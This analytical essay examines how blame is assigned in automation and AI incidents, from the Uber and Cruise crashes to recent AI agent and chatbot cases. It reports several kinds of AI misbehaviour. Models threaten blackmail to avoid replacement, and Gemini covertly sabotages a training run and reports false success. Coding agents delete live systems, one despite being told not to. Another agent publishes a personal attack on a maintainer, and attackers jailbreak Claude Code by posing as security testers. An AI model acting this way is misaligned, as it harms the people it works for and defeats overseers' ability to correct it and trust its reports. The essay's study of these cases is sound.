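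The idea also cannot show how much control a particular person had. Anyone who causes an accident with a machine could claim to be its crumple zone, so investigators still have to find out what the operator could have seen and done. They did this unusually well after a crash in Arizona.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

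The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was probably not at fault (Jenkins, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, 2018). She had seen video from the car, and said Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway". She thought a crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, and that Vasquez could apparently have done little. Phoenix New Times pointed out that her department had only just begun its investigation.

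The explanation then changed several times.

| Date | Who explained it | What they emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Tempe police chief | A pedestrian who stepped out of the dark |
| May 2018 | Federal investigators, preliminary report | Software that detected her about six seconds ahead, with emergency braking disabled |
| June 2018 | Tempe police | A driver streaming a television show |
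| March 2019 | Yavapai County prosecutor | No criminal liability for Uber |
| November 2019 | Federal investigators, final report | The driver, then Uber's safety management, the pedestrian and the state |
| September 2020 | Maricopa County prosecutors | The driver, charged with negligent homicide |

The federal investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign legal fault. Their final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contradicted much of the police chief's account. Streetlights lit the road, and the video had made it look far darker than it was. When police restaged the scene, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. Herzberg had been in the road for more than five seconds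 before the car hit her.

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that avoiding her would take harder braking than Uber allowed. This triggered a one-second pause, which Uber had programmed in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit. Uber had not set it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

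Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce erratic driving, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the first federal findings. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted system, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

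The evidence against Vasquez was strong too. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. Records from a video service showed her account streaming a show throughout the trip. NTSB investigators worked out from the road, the lighting and the brakes that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Vasquez told them she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed she had not. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the investigators that the company phone was on the seat and her own was in her purse.

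The investigators also asked why a trained driver would behave this way. People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. Supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage, yet in less than a year they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them. The division had no dedicated safety manager.

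The NTSB, an outside body with access to the data, still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. This added causes that the police had not considered, most of which Uber or the state could fix. Uber went back to two people per car, added live monitoring of their attention, and left the Volvo's braking system on.

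The criminal case stayed much narrower. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so a neighboring county decided whether to charge the company. Eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, that county's prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability", but did not explain why. Polk also warned that the crash video probably did not accurately show what had happened. Police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Maricopa County charged Vasquez on September 15, 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Safety advocates objected that charging her alone left out her employer, the carmaker and the designer of the road (Streetsblog, *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, 2020).

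In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that without a second employee in the car, a crash had been bound to happen eventually. Elish's term describes who was punished better than it describes what caused the crash, because Vasquez could probably have prevented Herzberg's death, but so could several people at Uber who were never prosecuted.

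### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. According to Cruise's own summary, engineers at the consulting firm Exponent found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

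By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Outsiders did not all learn the same things, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Audience | Video of the crash | Did Cruise mention the dragging at first? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip ending just before the Cruise car hit her | No |
| California's motor vehicle department | Disputed: the full video or only part of it | No |
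| Federal road safety agency | Full video over a poor connection, then a copy within hours | No |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | Full video | Yes, according to Cruise employees |
| California's utilities commission | None; employees say it declined an offer | No |

Early news reports had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and the law firm found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting them. What they said about the Nissan driver was true, but their account left out their own car's mistake. In meetings with regulators, staff let the "video speak for itself", even when a bad connection made it hard to follow. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024) reports that two people who had seen the video said the dragging was easy to miss. The law firm called this reliance on the video a "passive, nontransparent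 approach", according to Fortune (2024).

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm had interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the motor vehicle department had seen. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length in its report but did not mention General Motors' own. The firm's criticisms of Cruise are more credible than its conclusion about intent because they damaged its own client.

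California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise recalled its software, and its chief executive left, as did nine other people the company linked to its response. In 2024 the utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal road safety agency fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. That November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutors' case concerned a written report that left out the dragging, whereas the law firm had concentrated on the meetings. Even so, anyone who had relied on the firm's finding about intent would have had to reconsider it after the admission.

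### Grok, ChatGPT and Amazon's Kiro

With a chatbot or coding agent, the important evidence usually consists of instructions, conversations and logs that the company holds.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had violated company policy by making an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. It did not name the person. Critics thought another explanation was at least as likely, since Musk had often promoted the same claim himself. Three months earlier, an xAI co-founder had blamed a new employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

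The sameness of Grok's replies suggested to outsiders that someone had inserted an instruction, but they could not see who had inserted or approved it. xAI promised to review prompt changes, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its prompts. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, readers found a line in the published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed the line. Whether or not a rogue employee acted in May, xAI had let one person change what a public chatbot told its users without a second person checking, so the culprit would explain only part of the failure, as with the alleged saboteur at Bhopal.

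OpenAI has placed some of the responsibility for a user's suicide on the user himself. Adam Raine died at 16 in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and mentioned suicide far more often than he did. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages without anyone intervening. In its answer that November, OpenAI argued that his "misuse" of the product had at least partly caused his death. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way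 it was programmed to act.

Both sides' counts could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse. The complaint quotes parts of the conversations, but OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check whether the quotations are representative. Two of OpenAI's other statements weaken its defense. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. In California, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and it is hard to call such a common use unforeseeable. When OpenAI filed its answer, the case was headed for a jury trial and no court had ruled on the defense.

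In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an Amazon cloud service had gone down for 13 hours in December after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any tool or manual command could have done the same damage. It also stressed that the outage affected one service in one region.

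Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to blame the permissions. The newspaper's sources may have had grievances. Neither side published the logs, which would show what the engineer asked for and whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which makes sense under either account. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the outage, but the loose permissions don't explain why Kiro deleted the environment when an engineer with the same access might well not have.

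In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by Replit, a coding tools company, had deleted his live database after he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable and began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. He treated the lack of separation as Replit's responsibility, rather than blaming Lemkin for giving an experimental agent access to live data.

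### When the user is at fault

User error is a good explanation when the person knew the rule, had the information and time to follow it, and did something most people in the same position would not. The Tempe investigators checked each of these conditions. Vasquez knew the phone rule and had time to react, which counts against her. But 18 other drivers had broken the same rule under very light supervision, so her behavior was also a predictable result of how Uber ran its tests.

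For a coding agent, good evidence of user error would be a log showing that the agent asked permission to delete something, described the consequences correctly, and got the user's approval. An approval buried among hundreds of routine ones would be weaker evidence, because people stop reading the requests. For a chatbot, investigators could rerun the conversation many times on the same version, with and without the user's attempts to get around its safeguards. The company would have a strong case for blaming the user if the harmful answers appeared only after determined and unusual efforts, but a much weaker one if they also appeared in ordinary long conversations.

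The same questions apply to OpenAI's on-call staff, who were the people closest to the June 27 alert and would be easy to blame. OpenAI has not published enough about the staff's decision for anyone to answer these questions.

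## Disputes over whether an AI system acted on its own

Some accounts of an AI incident blame an operator for misusing a tool, while others describe a machine that did everything by itself and leave out the people who arranged the situation. Actual control can be divided in many ways between these extremes, because a person can set a goal and leave the method to the machine, or let it work for hours and still approve each serious step. Four widely reported cases between 2023 and 2026 led to arguments about how much people had arranged.

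### The drone that killed its operator

At a 2023 Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described an AI-controlled drone whose mission was to destroy enemy air defenses. A human operator could forbid a strike. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton said the system killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". He said that when its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with the drone.

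None of this happened, even in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* traces the story to the society's report of the summit. On June 2 the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who also denied that the service had run such a simulation.

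Hamilton did most of the exaggerating himself. He had said "We trained the system", and reporters reasonably took that to mean the Air Force had done so. The War Zone, a defense news site, compared the story to the *Terminator* films and later added the correction to its article. The Air Force's denial is believable because Hamilton's published remarks named no system or date that anyone could check, although the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny an embarrassing test.

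Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that such an outcome was plausible. Researchers have documented many real systems that exploit badly specified rewards, which supports his claim. But a thought experiment cannot show how often a machine would do this, and a person had invented everything the machine did in this one.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. According to the card, as quoted by Willison, emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

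In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included Anthropic's caveat that this happened when the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Anthropic said that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with decision-makers.

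A month later, Anthropic and outside collaborators reported similar tests on 16 models from several companies. Fortune (2025) gave blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

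The researchers had supplied the company, the threat, the secret and the limited options, but they had not told the models to blackmail anyone. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, wrote that he had iterated through "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude, and was then shocked that the same prompts worked on every other frontier model. A forum thread, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes his statement.

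Headlines have little room for the details of a test. Nolan (2025) told readers near the top of *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that the test was fictional, but the headline left this out. The BBC's headline reads like a description of how the product normally behaves. People who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that a real engineer had received a threat.

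The strongest political attack came almost a year later from David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump who has often criticized Anthropic. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Sacks said the researchers had "to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the result they wanted, which agrees with Lynch's account. Because the prompt was revised so many times to get this result, the 96 percent rate doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail people in ordinary use. The objection is weaker for other companies' models, because Lynch developed the prompts on Claude. Still, a scenario that pushes one model toward blackmail may push the others toward it for the same reason.

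Anthropic also wanted the result to make an impression. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That motive is a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose and described the scenario, though it does not change what the models wrote.

### The comparison with talking apes

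The most careful criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and was famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

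In AI research, the prompt could cue a model's behavior as a trainer might. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. The blackmail study showed that models can produce blackmail, but it provided much less evidence about their propensity to do so. The scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as the study's supplementary material acknowledged.

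Critics also thought the menacing stories in such studies caused much of the alarm. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody is alarmed if it wavers between the two. Researchers who give a model conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may be seeing the same wavering, but people cite their results as evidence of a threat to humanity.

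People retelling an incident can exaggerate how much an AI system did on its own. In 2023, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be a blind person. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

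Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the danger seriously, and they praise the field for releasing its data and code. Their comparison of models to actors is less convincing. They argue that playing a gangster onstage reveals little about how an actor behaves elsewhere, but a model with access to a real email account may not distinguish a performance from real life as an actor does.

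In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the reply of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as essentially that the company would not want Claude to commit blackmail even in an unrealistic situation. This is a good reason to run the test, but it does not answer the critics' main question of how likely the behavior is outside the test.

### What Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's later research partly supported the critics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which had not prepared them to act as agents with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably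 more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

This behavior looks much like the role-play that Summerfield and colleagues had suspected. Role-play explains the behavior but doesn't make it harmless, because an agent could also mistake a real workplace for a story. When a version of the 2025 study asked Claude Opus 4 whether its situation was real, the model said it was in an evaluation about 65 percent of the time and in real use about 21 percent. It was much more likely to blackmail when it said the situation was real, so the models were not simply playing along with a test.

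Kutasov and colleagues also tried to remove the behavior. The figures below are their averages across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining in very similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much training data |
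| Examples of advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1%, with far less training data |

The last result is the most encouraging because the advice did not resemble the tests. A company can bring a score close to zero by training a model on scenarios like the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model still misbehaved more often than later ones in situations unlike its training. A low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of good behavior until someone tests the model in different scenarios.

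*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), including one from the UK AI Security Institute, separates cases in which a model helps a user do harm from cases in which it pursues its own aim against the user's instructions. The same scenario could produce both. When asked to help a fictional founder close his company, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure and later removed a $35,000 payment to the founder from the records. In another run, it disobeyed the founder's orders and warned the investors.

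The study's clearest case of a model acting against instructions took place in a fictional AI laboratory, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opposed a planned training run. It secretly disabled the change the run was supposed to make, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when a manager asked direct questions. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 trials, though many intervened openly.

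Gemini had no instruction to sabotage the run. But the scenario gave it two months of history on the project, including messages in which it had objected twice and lost the argument. The researchers had therefore supplied a motive, though Gemini chose to act in secret. It also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

An Anthropic-backed study that finds the worst behavior in a competitor's model deserves some suspicion. Lynch and colleagues reduced that suspicion by publishing all 240 transcripts and warning readers not to rank the models. They had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model might only mean that they had not found the right setup for it. They answered one of the institute's complaints about anecdotes by reporting how often each behavior occurred, but their scenarios are still contrived.

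### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations that September. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It claimed that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, and called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

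According to Anthropic's own account, people chose the targets, built the software that coordinated the agents, and tricked Claude by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. They also approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take.

The AI's share of the work depends on what one counts. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the figures were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. By time, people did about 1 to 14 percent of the work, but if one counts approvals of the most serious steps, they did nearly all of it. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not explain the calculation.

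The attack reached several operations a second at its peak, which shows that nobody was typing each command. Anthropic wrote that this speed "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". That overstates the evidence, because ordinary scanning software is also fast. A log showing that Claude chose the next step after an unexpected result would be better evidence. Anthropic also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. This is one of the more credible parts of the report because it made the attack sound less impressive.

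Security researchers wanted evidence they could check. One consultant quoted in The Stack called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value" because it contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses or files that defenders can look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group asked to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. SC Media noted that companies making such claims usually provide these indicators, outside validation and statements from government agencies, but that victims and agencies often need time before they can speak.

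Others attacked Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would suit Anthropic and drive out open models. Meta had its own interest in the dispute because it had released open-weight models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* also described a reader who asked Claude whether the report contained any evidence that China was responsible. Claude correctly answered that it did not, since the published report asserts the attribution without supporting it, but neither Claude nor the reader could know what Anthropic had not published.

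The charge of regulatory capture does not fit Anthropic's report well. The attackers used one of the most closely guarded closed models, so the attack is a weak argument for restricting open ones. Anthropic also recommended sharing threat information and using AI for defense rather than passing new laws. A charge of self-promotion would be easier to support, because recommending AI for defense helps sell Claude, but neither charge bears on whether the attack took place.

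Later evidence has settled only part of this dispute. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack methods, added the campaign to its records. Its entry describes "human operators" who used Claude Code to automate their work and calls the link to China "likely". Both descriptions are more cautious than Anthropic's. But the entry repeats Anthropic's figure of about 30 targets and probably relies on Anthropic's report, so it is weak confirmation. The Hugging Face breach made it much more plausible that agents could carry out most of an intrusion, though it cannot show how much of this campaign Claude carried out.

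### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. According to Willison, the account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh as prejudiced. The post was about 1,100 words long and signed by "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad access to a computer and online accounts.

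Shambaugh then reconstructed the activity of his attacker's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack eight hours in, and considered this good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously. The continuous activity is good evidence that a machine was doing the work, since a person would have needed sleep, but it cannot show whether someone had told the machine to retaliate, as Shambaugh acknowledged.

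The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the post in which Shambaugh examined the operator's account. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent looked for scientific software to improve, and said they had supervised it only through replies of five to ten words. One typical reply was an instruction to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and afterward told the agent only to act more professionally. According to one sentence on this disputed point, the operator *did* tell the agent what to say or how to respond, but the context suggests that a "not" is probably missing.

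The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be "an asshole". It contained no order to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for defeating a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

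Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person posed as an AI. The 75 percent includes both the possibility that the operator gave the agent a combative personality and the possibility that the agent developed one by editing itself. These are informed guesses, but he gave evidence for each. The operator's clumsy spelling, for example, differed from the polished style of the agent's posts. But there were also reasons to suspect the operator, who was anonymous, could have invented the file, and left the agent running for six days after the attack.

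404 Media was more skeptical, writing of an "alleged AI agent" and pointing to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the activity clearly came from people pretending to be AIs. The Decoder presented the case as proof that theoretical risks were becoming real and linked it to Anthropic's blackmail tests. Ars Technica retracted an article because its reporter had used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh never said. Shambaugh worried that the vague retraction notice would lead readers to doubt the whole story, as some did.

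A few months later, in the introduction to a 2026 Anthropic study, Lynch and colleagues called the case a "real-world warning sign" and wrote that an autonomous agent had published the attack to "coerce" the maintainer into reversing his decision. They did not mention the personality file, the operator's statement or Shambaugh's doubts. "Coerce" is also a strong word, since the agent tried to shame Shambaugh but did not threaten to do anything if he refused. The case is still a reasonable warning, because on the most likely account a mildly combative personality and an inattentive operator were enough to produce the attack. It is weaker evidence that agents attack people without encouragement.

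Shambaugh himself thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters less than people suppose, because harassment that takes little effort and can't be traced is a danger either way. He is right about the danger to future targets, but the difference still matters for deciding what to do about it. If the operator ordered the attack, the obvious remedy is to make operators traceable and liable. If the agent did it unprompted, the companies that train the models also have a problem to fix.

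### Prompts, transcripts, operator logs and replication

In these disputes, the most useful fact is whether the idea of the harmful act first appeared in a person's message or in the model's output. In the first case, the model was following instructions, however skillfully. In the second, it contributed something of its own, though the setup may have made the idea almost inevitable.

Judging whether an AI system acted on its own requires both the full prompt and the full transcript. The prompt shows what people asked for but not what the model did. Without the prompt, a transcript can make obedience look like initiative. For example, a reader who saw GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker but not the researcher's suggestions could think the model had acted with less guidance than it did. Excerpts are especially risky because the person choosing them usually wants to make a point. Anthropic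 could support its figure for the espionage campaign without exposing any victim by publishing a count of human and AI actions and the rules it used for counting.

Operator logs cover what the model's transcript may miss, such as changes to a personality file, permissions granted, and decisions to leave an agent running. They matter most in the matplotlib case, where the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A dated history of the personality file would show who wrote the combative lines, and the operator's messages would show whether anyone asked for the attack. Without these records, an outsider can hardly improve on Shambaugh's estimate of the odds that the agent acted on its own.

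Replication can show how much the behavior depends on the setup. Researchers could give the same models Rathbun's personality file, reject their code many times in a closed test, and repeat the test with OpenClaw's standard file. If only Rathbun's file led to personal attacks, most of the explanation would lie with whoever wrote it. If both files did, the models themselves would need closer study. Researchers can also vary the blackmail scenario by removing the pressure or adding an honest way out. Even consistent results, however, would not prove what Rathbun's anonymous operator typed in February 2026.

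## How the breach was used in the fight over open models and regulation

Establishing how far an AI system acted on its own can take months, but policy arguments start within days. By the time OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, 2026, people had cited the Hugging Face breach in support of open-weight models, a federal power to shut AI systems down, a congressional investigation and an international ban on superintelligence. Most of them had held the same positions before July.

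### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists would have expected this. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three things that develop more or less separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and the political situation, including who holds office. When they line up, a policy window opens briefly. Advocates keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to, so the solution is often older than the problem.

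In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can open such a window. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade and passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. Birkland also found that events have more effect when organized groups are ready to use them.

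The breach fits his definition well, and many groups already had proposals ready. A proposal that predates the breach may still be good, since people who foresaw a danger would naturally have prepared a remedy. But because the breach did not shape the remedy, someone has to check that it fits. One way is to imagine the remedy already in force in spring 2026 and ask whether it would have changed anything.

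### What open-model advocates made of the breach

In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an attack, so that a provider's filter could not block them and they would not have to send stolen credentials to an outside provider. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

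After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a much broader lesson about openness, saying the breach "proves a point we've long believed", according to Common Dreams.

The fight over open models had meanwhile intensified for a different reason. On the day of Hugging Face's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight model. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that on July 22 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. Moonshot denied it. Officials had already floated restrictions on Chinese open models several times.

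Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Fierce Network counted 77 signatories, including Hugging Face, Microsoft and Meta. The *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 20 companies, which may be an early count, since OpenAI and Google signed after publication. On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which cited the breach and asked policymakers to treat open models "as defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, so it gains when more organizations run their own models.

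Sherman (2026) gave the most detailed version of the argument in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had refused to help, and US policy would have kept an American company from defending its own networks.

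This overstates the case. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 with analyzing the attack log in hours instead of days, but not with detecting the intruder or shutting it out. A ban on Chinese models would also have left American and European open-weight models available. They were probably weaker, but Hugging Face did not mention trying one. Sherman makes a stronger argument when he says officials should test which models help defenders instead of sorting them by country.

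The breach shows that an investigator needs a model that will read malicious code. Companies with closed models could meet that need by verifying defenders in advance, and OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in such a program after the breach. But a defender who uses a hosted model still has to send the attack data to another company, so the privacy argument for open models still holds. Government policy may have been partly responsible for the lockout. Platformer reported that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release.

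### What critics of open weights made of it

Around the time of OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning officials about powerful open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. Both companies sell access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would help their business.

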